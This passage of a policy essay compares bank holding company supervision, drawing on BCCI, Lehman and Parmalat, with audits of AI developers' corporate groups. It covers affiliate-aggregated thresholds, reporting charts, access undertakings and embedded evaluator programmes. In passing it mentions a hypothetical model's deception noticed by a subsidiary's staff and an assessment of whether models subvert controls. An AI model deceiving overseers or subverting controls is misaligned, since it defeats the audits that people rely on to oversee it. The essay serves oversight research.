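If Parent held a 4% stake instead, it would normally be presumed not to control Chips LLC, even though the lease still provided all of Chips LLC's revenue. The test starts from votes, so it can miss a supplier that depends entirely on one customer. The Bank Service Company Act separately lets bank regulators examine outside firms that do certain work for banks, whoever owns those firms. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that Fed examiners had visited an Amazon facility in Virginia, because banks keep data on Amazon's computers.

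The bank test works well for divided control because it allows for more than one controller. The rule, reproduced in Debevoise's *Control and Divestiture Proceedings* (2020), applies the 25% threshold to "any class of voting securities". Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and its Founder LLC each hold special shares with voting power, so both would probably count as controllers. So would the OpenAI Foundation and Microsoft, if their stakes in OpenAI Group PBC carry votes.

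The Bank Holding Company Act would work less well as a model for a group controlled by an individual, such as Elon Musk's, because it applies only to companies. The definition of a company in BankersOnline's *Regulation Y* covers corporations, partnerships and trusts but not individuals. Under a similar rule for AI developers, Musk would not count as a parent, so SpaceX would be at the top of its group, and Musk Industries LLC, which receives lease payments from xAI, would be outside the group.

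### Structure reports and public identifiers

Once the Fed knows which companies a group controls, it collects several kinds of report about them.

| Report | What it contains | When |
|---|---|---|
| FR Y-6 | Organisation chart, directors, officers, and holders of 5% or more of the parent's votes | Every year |
| FR Y-10 | New, sold, renamed or closed companies, and changes in who controls them | Within 30 days of the change |
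| FR Y-9C | Consolidated accounts | Every quarter, for groups with at least $3 billion in assets |
| FR Y-11 | Separate accounts for certain subsidiaries that are not banks | Every quarter or every year, depending on size |

The Fed also gives each company a permanent number, called an RSSD ID, and publishes each group's hierarchy on the website of its National Information Center. The number stays the same when a company changes its name, and the site records when each company joined or left the group.

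Unlike the subsidiary lists in securities filings, the Fed's chart would include Tuning LLC even if it owned almost nothing. But the chart would show only that Parent owns it. The Fed's forms cover ownership and money, so nobody could learn from them that Tuning LLC had trained a model.

### BCCI

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) shows what a group can hide when no regulator has such a chart. When regulators closed it on 5 July 1991, it had about 380 offices in nearly 70 countries, according to the BIS's *The Insolvency Liquidation of a Multinational Bank* (1992).

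| Part of the group | Where it was formed | Offices | Auditor until 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCCI Holdings | Luxembourg | None of its own | Ernst & Whinney |
| BCCI S.A. | Luxembourg | 47 branches | Ernst & Whinney |
| BCCI Overseas | Cayman Islands | 63 branches | Price Waterhouse |
| Other subsidiaries and affiliates | Many countries | 255 | Divided between the two firms |

No authority supervised the whole BCCI group. *The Regulators*, a chapter of Senators John Kerry and Hank Brown's 1992 report on BCCI, explains how each regulator left the job to others. Luxembourg did not supervise the group because BCCI did no banking business there. The Cayman Islands did not regulate the banks they licensed. BCCI ran its business from London, but the Bank of England considered it a foreign bank and therefore the responsibility of Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands.

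Dividing the audit between two firms had similar effects. BCCI's central treasury was part of the Cayman bank, which Price Waterhouse audited. In 1985 the treasury had to recognise a loss of about $500 million, roughly the group's entire capital. Ernst & Whinney, which audited the holding company, first heard about the loss in February 1986. The firm told BCCI that one auditor should cover the whole group and that management had to change, and it later resigned. The treasury manager who took the blame told associates that many of the losses were false entries made over several years to show fictitious profits.

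BCCI also secretly owned an American bank, First American. In 1981 the Fed had approved the bank's purchase by a group of Middle Eastern investors, whose lawyers gave assurances that BCCI was neither financing nor directing the deal. BCCI had in fact lent heavily against the bank's shares. Those loans were on the books of BCCI companies abroad, and the Fed did not see auditors' reports on them until around the end of 1990.

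The separation between BCCI's companies mostly affected outsiders. *BCCI's Criminality*, another chapter of the senators' report, records the liquidators' conclusion that in several respects the group "appears to have conducted its affairs as a single entity". The group moved money and loans between its companies as convenient, while an outside auditor of any one company could see only one side of each transaction.

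BCCI's auditor, Price Waterhouse, was also a group of legal entities. When a Senate subcommittee subpoenaed Price Waterhouse after BCCI collapsed, the American firm handed over its records on BCCI's US offices. The records of the worldwide audit belonged to the British firm, a separate partnership, which refused to provide them and argued that it was not subject to an American subpoena.

BCCI's structure only partly explains why its fraud lasted so long. Price Waterhouse audited the whole group from 1987 and approved its accounts for several years, despite finding missing loan files and unpaid interest. Senior managers and major borrowers were deceiving the auditor with forged documents. The Bank of England knew about large losses and evidence of fraud from the spring of 1990, but it spent more than a year trying to keep BCCI open. It changed course only when Price Waterhouse reported that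 it could not tell how far the fraud went, and when an indictment by the Manhattan district attorney looked likely.

John Heimann, New York's chief bank regulator, had more success against BCCI than any later regulator, though he knew much less about it. In the 1970s he stopped a front man for BCCI from buying a bank in the state. He had no proof of fraud, but he had found that BCCI had two auditors, no central regulator and no consolidated accounts, and concluded that nobody could determine its true financial position.

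### Refusing banks that cannot be supervised

Governments turned Heimann's reasoning into a rule. A minister told Parliament that Lord Justice Bingham, who led the British inquiry into BCCI, considered the most important lesson to be that group structures which deny supervisors a clear view should be outlawed (Hansard, 1992). Bingham also concluded that the Bank of England had been obliged to refuse a licence to any group whose business it could not understand. The minister replied that no one had established concrete evidence of malpractice in 1979, when the Bank first licensed BCCI, but under Bingham's approach the Bank would not have needed such evidence to refuse a licence.

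The Foreign Bank Supervision Enhancement Act, which Congress passed in December 1991, requires a foreign bank to get the Fed's approval before opening a U.S. branch. The Fed may not approve the branch unless authorities in the bank's home country supervise the whole group or are actively working towards this. The Fed can also close existing offices if the home country is making no progress towards such supervision.

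A related provision, which also covers American companies, requires the Fed to reject any application to acquire a bank if the company does not give adequate assurances that it will provide information about itself "and any affiliate". The applicant therefore has to arrange access to information about its affiliates before the Fed will approve the acquisition. An AI auditor who discovers halfway through an audit that another company in the group holds the training logs has much less bargaining power than the Fed.

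The Basle Committee, a body of bank supervisors from the main industrial countries, adopted similar rules for international banks. The Basle Committee's *Minimum Standards for the Supervision of International Banking Groups* (1992) has four parts:

1. A home supervisor receives consolidated information on the whole group, checks it, and can prevent structures that hinder supervision.
2. Both the home and host supervisors must consent before a bank opens an office in another country.
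3. The home supervisor can gather information from the bank's foreign offices.
4. If any of this is missing, the host country can restrict the bank or keep it out.

*Basle Committee minimum standards* (1992), a law journal article, argued that the new standards had gaps and did not significantly improve regulation. Four years later, the Basle Committee and a group of offshore supervisors published 29 recommendations for overcoming problems in applying the standards (Basle Committee, 1996). Bank secrecy laws were one of the main obstacles.

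The American version did constrain banks. Several Chinese banks opened US branches under the exception for countries that were working towards group supervision, but none could buy an American bank until 2012. That year the Fed first accepted that China supervised its banks on a consolidated basis, and let the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China buy most of a small bank in New York.

### Making parents support their banks

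A bank holding company must serve as a "source of strength" for its banks, which means providing money if they get into trouble. The Fed put this duty in its regulations in 1984 but had difficulty enforcing it. MCorp, a Texas holding company, went to court in 1989 rather than put its remaining assets into its failing banks. An appeals court held that the Fed could not force it to. In 1991 the Supreme Court set that ruling aside because MCorp had sued too early, without deciding whether the Fed had this power. Congress wrote the duty into a statute in 2010.

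A narrower duty is easier to enforce. When a bank's capital falls too low, the bank must submit a plan to restore it. Under the U.S. Code, regulators may accept the plan only if each company that controls the bank guarantees that the bank will comply until it has had adequate capital, on average, for four consecutive quarters. The guarantee is limited to 5% of the bank's assets at the time it became undercapitalised. For a bank with $10 billion in assets, the parent would risk at most $500 million.

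This is a compromise between limited liability and making the parent pay for everything. The parent knows the maximum it can lose. But the guarantee takes effect as capital runs low, which a regulator can see from quarterly reports, whereas the $1 billion hospital accident in the example group would happen without such warning.

### Intermediate holding companies

A large foreign bank may own an American bank, a securities dealer and a leasing company, each through a different parent abroad, with no American company above all three. Since July 2016, the Fed has required a foreign bank with $50 billion or more in US assets, excluding those held by its branches, to put its American subsidiaries under a single US intermediate holding company. The holding company has its own capital and board-level risk committee and files consolidated reports, so the Fed has one party to examine.

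The Fed had a recent reason to want this. Barclays in 2010 and Deutsche Bank in 2012 had reorganised their American subsidiaries so that their US parent companies no longer counted as bank holding companies, which let them avoid new capital requirements without giving up their American business.

The intermediate holding company still doesn't include all of a foreign bank's American business. Branches belong directly to the foreign bank and stay outside the intermediate company, so a bank can shrink that company by moving business to a branch. A group can also record an American client's trades abroad. In 2021 Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion when Archegos, a New York investment firm, collapsed. Credit Suisse had an American intermediate holding company by then, but most of the Archegos positions were on the books of its British companies.

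### Resolution plans

Since 2012 the largest banks have had to submit resolution plans, or "living wills", which explain how the group could go through bankruptcy without a public rescue. To write one, a bank has to work out which company in the group employs the staff, owns the software and holds the contracts that each business needs. Regulators can require a simpler structure if they find that one company's failure would disable the others.

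In 2014 the Fed and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation criticised the early resolution plans of 11 large banks for unrealistic assumptions and for failing to make the necessary changes. In April 2016 they jointly rejected five banks' plans, including that of Wells Fargo. Wells Fargo's revised plan still did not show how it would simplify its legal entities or keep their shared services running. That December the regulators barred it from setting up international banking entities or buying any non-bank subsidiary until it fixed the plan, which it did within months.

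That penalty fitted the problem well. A bank that could not explain its existing companies was not allowed to add certain new ones.

### Whether complexity makes banks riskier

Large banks have far more subsidiaries than any AI developer is known to have. *A Structural View of U.S. Bank Holding Companies* (Avraham, Selvaggi and Vickery, 2012) used the Fed's structure data to count 3,391 at JPMorgan Chase, 3,115 at Goldman Sachs and 2,884 at Morgan Stanley. Many were funds or vehicles for a single investment. This count was possible only because of the reporting rules, and no comparable figures exist for OpenAI or xAI.

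*Complexity in Large U.S. Banks* (Goldberg and Meehl, 2020) reports that the largest groups had fewer legal entities than before the 2008 crisis, but that the range of industries those entities worked in had shifted more than it had shrunk. Closing even hundreds of dormant companies may therefore not make a bank much easier to understand.

Correa and Goldberg tested how complexity affects risk in *Bank Complexity, Governance, and Risk*, using data on large American banking groups from 1996 to 2018. Groups with more legal entities tended to have less risk specific to themselves and less liquidity risk (trouble raising cash), apparently because they were more diversified. But they were more exposed to shocks that hit the whole financial system. When regulation pushed groups to simplify, their liquidity risk rose but their contribution to system-wide risk fell, and system-wide risk is probably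 the kind that matters most to the public.

*Business Complexity and Risk Management* (Chernobai, Ozdagli and Wang, 2021) found clearer harm among banks that expanded into new lines of business after the United States relaxed its rules in the late 1990s. These banks had more losses from fraud, errors and failed controls than similar firms that the old rules had not held back. The pattern suggested that managers had lost track of the business rather than taken deliberate gambles. That problem is closer to what an AI auditor worries about, but the study measured the variety of businesses and not the number of companies, so its findings may not apply to a developer with one main product and 40 subsidiaries.

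### Where group supervision failed

Before 2008, banks sponsored vehicles that bought mortgages and other loans with money borrowed for a few weeks or months at a time. The vehicles had almost no equity, and a charitable trust often owned their shares, so the banks did not have to consolidate many of them. The sponsor usually promised to lend to the vehicle or buy its assets if investors stopped lending.

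The capital rules gave banks a reason to hold loans in separate vehicles. A bank typically needed $8 billion of capital for $100 billion of loans on its own books. If a vehicle held the loans and the bank promised it a short-term credit line, the bank needed as little as $0.8 billion.

*Securitization without Risk Transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) shows that banks bore most of the losses when investors stopped lending to their off-balance-sheet vehicles in 2007. That December, Citigroup took $49 billion of assets from seven vehicles onto its balance sheet, even though it had no legal duty to rescue them. Regulators had known who controlled Citigroup, but they had defined the group by ownership, which left out companies linked to it by promises and reputation. Accounting standard-setters tightened the consolidation test in 2009, and the Fed's 2020 rule presumes that a company controls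 any other company it consolidates in its accounts.

The Fed did not supervise the investment bank Lehman Brothers or its four main rivals because they were not bank holding companies. In 2004 the SEC offered more flexible capital rules to investment banks that volunteered to have it supervise their whole group, and all five joined. The New York Times reported in 2008 that the agency had assigned seven people to examine the parent companies, which had combined assets of more than $4 trillion.

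Lehman used its group structure to make itself look safer. Near the end of each quarter it moved assets off its balance sheet through Repo 105 transactions, which were loans that it recorded as sales. No American law firm would confirm that they were true sales, so Lehman ran them through its London subsidiary, relying on a legal opinion under English law. The court-appointed examiner, Anton Valukas, found in 2010 that this removed about $50 billion from the balance sheet in the second quarter of 2008.

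Lehman went bankrupt that September. Published counts of its companies range from 209 registered subsidiaries to almost 3,000 legal entities, depending on what the count includes. Trading partners struggled to work out which Lehman company owed them money, which was a major reason governments created the legal entity identifier. The SEC closed its programme eleven days after the bankruptcy. Its chairman, Christopher Cox, concluded that "voluntary regulation does not work", pointing out that the banks could leave the programme whenever they liked.

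### How far the comparison holds for AI

Bank regulators' main advantage is that they can refuse a bank the charter it needs to open and the deposit insurance that few banks could survive without. AI developers need no comparable permission to train a model. New York's disclosure statement comes closest, but a developer obtains it by filing information, without having to satisfy an official that its corporate structure allows supervision.

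Banks also report in a common unit, money, so an examiner can check a loan on one company's books against the matching debt on another's. Compute records have no equivalent check, and a count of operations cannot be added to a count of deception incidents, so group-wide reports on AI would need to track compute, copies of the model and incidents separately.

The largest American banks also have teams of resident examiners who follow them all year. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compares the biggest banks in each Fed district, which get extra attention, with similar banks in other districts that do not. The closely watched banks held safer loans but did not grow more slowly or earn less. This is good evidence that people with continuing access achieve more than reports alone, at least for risks that supervisors know how to recognise.

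Bank rules mostly become stricter as a bank's assets grow, and the Fed plans to raise the thresholds at which tougher standards apply (Berry, 2026, *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*). Basing rules on size may be sensible for banks, since larger banks usually do more damage when they fail, but a dollar threshold could miss a company like Research LLC.

AI auditors would have far fewer groups to examine than the Fed, which supervises thousands of holding companies, and no frontier developer is known to have a structure as tangled as BCCI's.

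Silicon Valley Bank's collapse in March 2023 shows that understanding a group's structure is not enough to supervise it effectively. The group was simple by the standards of large banks, and the Fed supervised all of it. According to the Fed's own review, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers. Supervisors had identified many of its weaknesses but had not made it fix them in time.

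## Designing audits that cover the whole group

Bank supervisors examine a bank's whole business because a failure in its internal processes can quickly make a safe product dangerous. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes a similar approach to AI, in which the law would apply to large developers rather than to particular models or uses.

Some argue that rules for models above a compute threshold miss important risks. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047. Other risks, such as an employee sabotaging safety systems or a foreign government stealing a training method, don't come from a model at all. A law aimed at developers could instead require regular reports on everything a company trains, stores or deploys, so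 nobody would have to decide when a modified model becomes a new one.

### A trigger that counts the whole group

Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording for such a law. It would cover an "individual or entity" that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

Suppose Research LLC and Tuning LLC each spend $600 million a year. Together they spend $1.2 billion, but neither is covered by the literal words. The paper elsewhere mentions regulating "closely related groups of entities", so its authors probably meant to include such a pair. A repaired version could read:

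> A covered frontier developer is a person that carries out frontier AI research and development and that, together with its affiliates and anyone acting in concert with it, spent more than $1 billion on that work last year or plans to do so this year. Payments among them do not count toward the total.

The last sentence prevents double counting. If $300 million of Research LLC's spending is its fee to Tuning LLC, which spends the money on reinforcement learning, that $300 million counts only once. The two companies have then spent $900 million together, which is below the threshold.

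Ball and Ramakrishnan expect some developers to try splitting their spending across companies. They argue that courts and regulators already have ways to deal with this, and that evasion would be obvious because there are few frontier developers. But an obvious split can still be lawful if the statute counts each company's spending separately.

Two of the four techniques listed, piercing the corporate veil and substantive consolidation, were designed to deal with unpaid debts. Substantive consolidation pools the assets and debts of bankrupt companies, usually as a last resort. A third technique, the control test in banking, works because Congress wrote it into a statute.

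The fourth, the "integrated enterprise" test, is the closest match because courts use it to decide whether related companies together meet a threshold. The main federal law against job discrimination covers employers with at least 15 employees. Many courts decide whether to count related companies' staff together by looking at whether the companies share operations, management, control of labour relations and ownership. However, in *Papa v. Katy Industries* (1999), the federal appeals court in Chicago rejected that test and said it would combine affiliates only in narrower cases, such as when a business had split itself up to escape the law. A developer could not be sure which approach a court would take, so it would be better to write into the trigger that affiliates are counted together.

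Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, disagree with using developer-level thresholds. Writing in a personal capacity from the Institute for Law & AI, they prefer combining compute thresholds with other measures, because compute is measurable, tracks a model's capabilities fairly well and is hard to circumvent.

Training a powerful model generally takes a great many operations, but a law must still specify whose operations count. California's SB 53 uses a compute threshold, which the example group may escape by dividing the work among its companies. A compute threshold prevents this only if the law first counts all the compute that went into the finished model, whoever performed it, and then decides which company is responsible. An auditor can trace that compute by matching saved copies of the model. Research budgets have no comparable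 link to a model, so a law could sensibly cover a group that exceeds either a compute threshold or a research budget threshold.

### Rules for reporting, access and liability

A trigger determines which groups the law covers. The auditor then needs rules that give it access to the whole group's records and make someone responsible for them.

| Rule | Main cost | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|
| File and update a chart of every group company, and of outside firms that train or host the model or own its chips | Staff time, and the risk of revealing business plans | The group writes the chart and can leave a company off |
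| Make one company answerable for all reports | New reporting lines between companies | That company may truthfully not know what staff elsewhere have seen |
| Add up compute across affiliates, including rented capacity | Detailed logs of every training run | An auditor has few independent records to check the logs against |
| Give the auditor access to every subsidiary | More people can see trade secrets | Foreign secrecy laws, and suppliers that the group doesn't control |
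| Forbid splitting work to avoid a threshold | Uncertainty about ordinary reorganisations | The state may have to prove why the group split the work |
| Make group companies jointly liable | Higher borrowing costs for safe subsidiaries | The group can hand risky work to an independent firm with few assets |

The Federal Reserve's 30-day deadline for banks to report changes would be too long for the chart, because Research LLC could finish its stage of the training in 23 days on a large enough cluster. The group should therefore add a company to the chart before that company starts training a model or receives its weights.

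The answerable company should be high enough in the group to give orders to the others, and the regulator should be able to reject the group's choice. At Anthropic it could be Anthropic, PBC, so nobody would first have to settle whether the trust or the Founder LLC controls the company. To stop the answerable company from pleading ignorance, the law could treat anything that staff of a group company learn about an incident as known to the answerable company 48 hours later. In the earlier example, staff at Europe Ltd noticed the model's deception on 1 March, so the reporting clock would start on 3 March instead of 20 March.

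A contract with an auditor binds only the companies that sign it. Parent can order its subsidiaries to cooperate, but it would be safer for each to sign a short undertaking to do so. Research LLC could add a clause to its lease with Chips LLC letting the auditor inspect records of how the processors were used. Anthropic would need a similar clause, limited to its own machine time, in its contract with SpaceX for an auditor to check its use of the Colossus clusters.

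The rule against splitting could depend on purpose, as the US rule for cash transactions does. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and breaking up a transaction to avoid the report is a crime. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), a gambler who owed a casino $160,000 had bought cheques from several banks, each for less than $10,000. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction because the government had not proved that he knew splitting the payments was illegal. Congress removed the need to prove that knowledge later the same year, but prosecutors still have to prove that the defendant meant to avoid the report.

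Parent could probably give a tax or staffing reason for having two LLCs, so a better main rule is to add affiliates together automatically, whatever the group's motive. The purpose rule would be a backup for companies with different owners that divide a project between them.

### The rules applied to the example group

Suppose the group chooses Parent as the answerable company and all six rules apply.

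| Entity | Training operations counted | Auditor's access | Jointly liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | None of its own; reports the total | Direct | Yes |
| Research LLC | 8×10^25 | Through its undertaking | Yes |
| Tuning LLC | 4×10^25 | Through its undertaking | Yes |
| Services Inc. | None | Through its undertaking | Yes |
| Europe Ltd | None | Through its undertaking | Yes |
| Chips LLC | None, because Research LLC used the processors | Through the lease, for usage records only | No |

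Parent reports 1.2×10^26 operations, which puts the group above the threshold in California and New York. The chart lists Chips LLC as a supplier with a 20% link to the group. Chips LLC's outside investors are still protected from liability for the group's accidents, and the auditor can still see how many processors the company supplied.

If Parent then sold Tuning LLC to outside investors but kept hiring it to finish Parent's models, Tuning LLC's operations would still count, because the two companies would be acting in concert. But Tuning LLC would no longer share the group's liability. To fix this, the law could make Parent liable for harm caused by training it commissioned.

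### How financial auditors divide the work

Financial auditors have long had to give one opinion on a group whose companies they cannot all visit. Under the international standard ISA 600, one firm, the group auditor, signs the opinion, and other firms, the component auditors, examine parts of the group. The group auditor decides where in the group the risks are, tells the component auditors what to do, and reviews their evidence. It remains responsible for the whole opinion and is normally not allowed to mention the other firms in its report. American standards also let a lead auditor divide responsibility with another firm by disclosing which part of the group that firm audited.

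The revised standard, in force for financial years starting from mid-December 2023, lets the group auditor define components by business activity or location rather than by legal entity. An auditor of an AI developer could similarly treat the training of one model as a component, even if two companies carried it out.

The Italian dairy group Parmalat shows how dividing a group's audit between firms can fail. Grant Thornton's Italian firm was Parmalat's main auditor until 1999, when Italian law required a change. Deloitte's Italian firm took over the group audit, but Grant Thornton continued to audit some subsidiaries, including Bonlat, a Cayman Islands company whose 2002 accounts showed €3.95 billion held at Bank of America.

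Grant Thornton had accepted a letter that appeared to come from Bank of America and confirmed the balance of a Parmalat group account. In December 2003 the bank announced that the account did not exist and the letter was forged. Parmalat entered insolvency proceedings within days. Deloitte had publicly questioned a different Cayman investment that autumn, after approving the group's financial statements for several years.

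The rotation law was meant to bring in a new auditor with a fresh view, but the old auditor kept auditing the subsidiary where the fraud was easiest to hide. A single auditor for the whole group might also have missed the fraud if it had accepted the same letter. A group auditor of an AI developer should therefore examine the most important companies itself and get evidence directly from outside parties. To check Tuning LLC's 4×10^25 operations, for example, it should ask the cloud provider for the bills instead of accepting copies from the group.

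The comparison with financial audits has limits. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that an auditor could cleanly verify, and that nobody has settled how to measure whether a model might undermine human control. Facts about the corporate group are easier to standardise. An auditor can verify which company owns a model or how many processors it rented without first agreeing on how dangerous the model is.

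### What AI assessors can see now

AI developers have recently given outside assessors much more access, mostly by agreement rather than legal requirement. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), the evaluator METR worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access".

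According to a Ukrainian news report (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*), the new terms give six METR researchers company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic gave up its veto but can require redactions in narrow categories, including customer data and details of model architecture.

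OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-level access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that the pilot programme appeared much more restrictive. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Goodfire, METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes OpenAI's announcement on the scope of METR's work. Apollo Research and Transluce described their own terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, respectively.

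| Assessor | What defines the scope | Length |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk staff | Continuing |
| METR at OpenAI, first phase | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | – |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models subvert controls during training, tests or internal use | Four months |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected alignment evaluations and a handful of models | Six weeks |

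These scopes follow job roles, training runs and research questions rather than legal entities. An assessor may therefore be able to follow a training run from one company into another without negotiating separate access. But a scope based on one stage of training can leave out a stage that another company carried out. In the example group, an assessment of the largest reinforcement learning run would cover Tuning LLC's 4×10^25 operations and could miss Research LLC's 8×10^25.

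Transluce's published terms refer to "OpenAI" and name no operating subsidiary. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. If OpenAI refused a request because another company held the data, Transluce could at least publish the refusal and explain how it affected the findings. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo Research may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. For a corporate group, the attestation should state which companies it covers.

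METR has also tried assessing developers at set times instead of when they release a model. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* calls that exercise "entity-based rather than model-specific". Participants gave METR access to their most capable internal models and information about how they used AI internally. "Entity" here means the developer as a whole, the sense Ball and Ramakrishnan had in mind, so the word alone doesn't specify which affiliates a developer has to include.

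The terms that state officials negotiated for OpenAI's 2025 restructuring are clearer about subsidiaries. Delaware's terms give the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee authority over the safety practices of OpenAI and its "controlled affiliates", including the power to halt a model's release. The terms don't list those affiliates, but they would include OpenAI OpCo because it is in the main chain of ownership. They might not include Stargate LLC, in which OpenAI reportedly holds 40%. California's agreement applies to the Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, and affects the companies below the PBC mainly through the PBC's control of them.

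These powers belong to the Foundation rather than to an outside auditor. But the committee will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, and Transluce can bring it disputes over access. A body with authority over the whole group can therefore follow up on what an assessor could not see. The committee is less independent than a regulator because the Foundation's board overlaps with the company's.

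### Investors and cloud partners without control

The hardest companies to classify as inside or outside an audit's scope are those that can influence a developer without controlling it, and Microsoft is the clearest example. *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure* (Vaithyanathan, 2026) recounts that Britain's competition authority found Microsoft had a high degree of "material influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, had informal access to its governance, held an exclusive licence to its intellectual property and was its exclusive supplier of compute. The authority nevertheless concluded that Microsoft did not have de facto control.

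It gave weight to OpenAI's growing independence, including new investors and a revised contract that replaced Microsoft's exclusive supply rights with a right of first refusal. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up that right and disclosed a stake of roughly 27%. Microsoft's influence thus changed form several times but stayed below the legal threshold for control. According to Vaithyanathan, competition authorities in four jurisdictions have reviewed eight deals between AI developers and large technology companies since late 2023 and found that nearly all fell outside merger law.

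A lower threshold for control would cover more of these companies, but Vaithyanathan warns that a test broad enough to detect dispersed influence would also include ordinary investments. An audit law can avoid much of this problem by giving influential outsiders fewer duties than affiliates. It could require them to keep and produce relevant records without counting their compute toward the developer's total or making them pay for the developer's accidents.

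That duty could apply to any company that supplies at least 10% of the compute used to train a covered model, or that has a contractual right to direct the model's training or delay its release. An investor with a 27% stake and no such role would appear on the chart but would not have to give auditors access to its files. Microsoft would have had to produce usage records when it was OpenAI's exclusive compute supplier. Its duty today would depend on how much training compute it still supplies, which an auditor could check each year.

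The 10% figure is only a starting point. A developer could use 11 equal suppliers to keep each one below 10%, so the auditor should also be able to require records from smaller suppliers when the developer's logs contain discrepancies.

### Cost, secrecy and conflicting laws

A large developer could probably afford such audits. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI, a total of two person-years. At an assumed $500,000 per person-year, that comes to $1 million, or 0.01% of the example group's annual revenue. Even ten teams of that size would cost only 0.1%. Audits would be much harder for a start-up to afford, which is a good reason to keep the spending and compute thresholds high.

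Confidentiality is a more serious objection. Anthropic describes compute and training information as commercially sensitive, and a group-wide auditor would see more of it than an auditor of one company. A stolen training method could also help a hostile state.

METR's work at Anthropic suggests that developers can show such information to outsiders but are reluctant to let them publish it. METR staff reviewed internal data on training compute and held about 15 interviews over 11 weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR could share its highest-level conclusions in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on much of the assessment.

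A regulator could receive the full report while the public gets a shorter one. The public version could confirm that the chart is complete, that the group exceeded a compute threshold and that the auditor had access to every company it asked to see. None of this requires publishing the exact number of operations or the training method.

The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) recommends regulating the whole network of subsidiaries, resellers and investors. Its example is QuaDream, an Israeli spyware company that set up a subsidiary outside Israel to reach European customers after export controls restricted it. That breadth makes sense for identifying who is buying a dangerous product. An audit of a developer has a narrower purpose, and questioning every investor and reseller would take time the auditor needs for the companies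 that train and run models. The paper's suggestion to track key people as well as companies is more useful for audits, because an engineer who works for two companies can reveal a link that the ownership chart omits.

Different jurisdictions may also draw the group's boundaries differently, as California, New York and the EU already do. Developers could keep one detailed chart showing each company's owners and role, and regulators could apply their own tests to it. Developers would then not need to prepare several charts, though they would still have to comply with each law.

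Two countries' laws conflict directly when one demands records that the other forbids a company to release. For years, China would not let American inspectors examine the audit files of Chinese companies listed in New York. In 2020 Congress required the SEC to ban trading in such companies' shares if inspectors were shut out for three years in a row. China agreed to inspections in August 2022, and that December the American audit regulator announced that it had gained complete access.

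The threat worked because the companies wanted access to American investors. A regulator without a similar sanction could still require auditors to name any subsidiary whose records they could not inspect, and forbid the group from training or storing covered models in those subsidiaries. The group could keep its foreign sales office but could not use it to hide work that the law is meant to cover.
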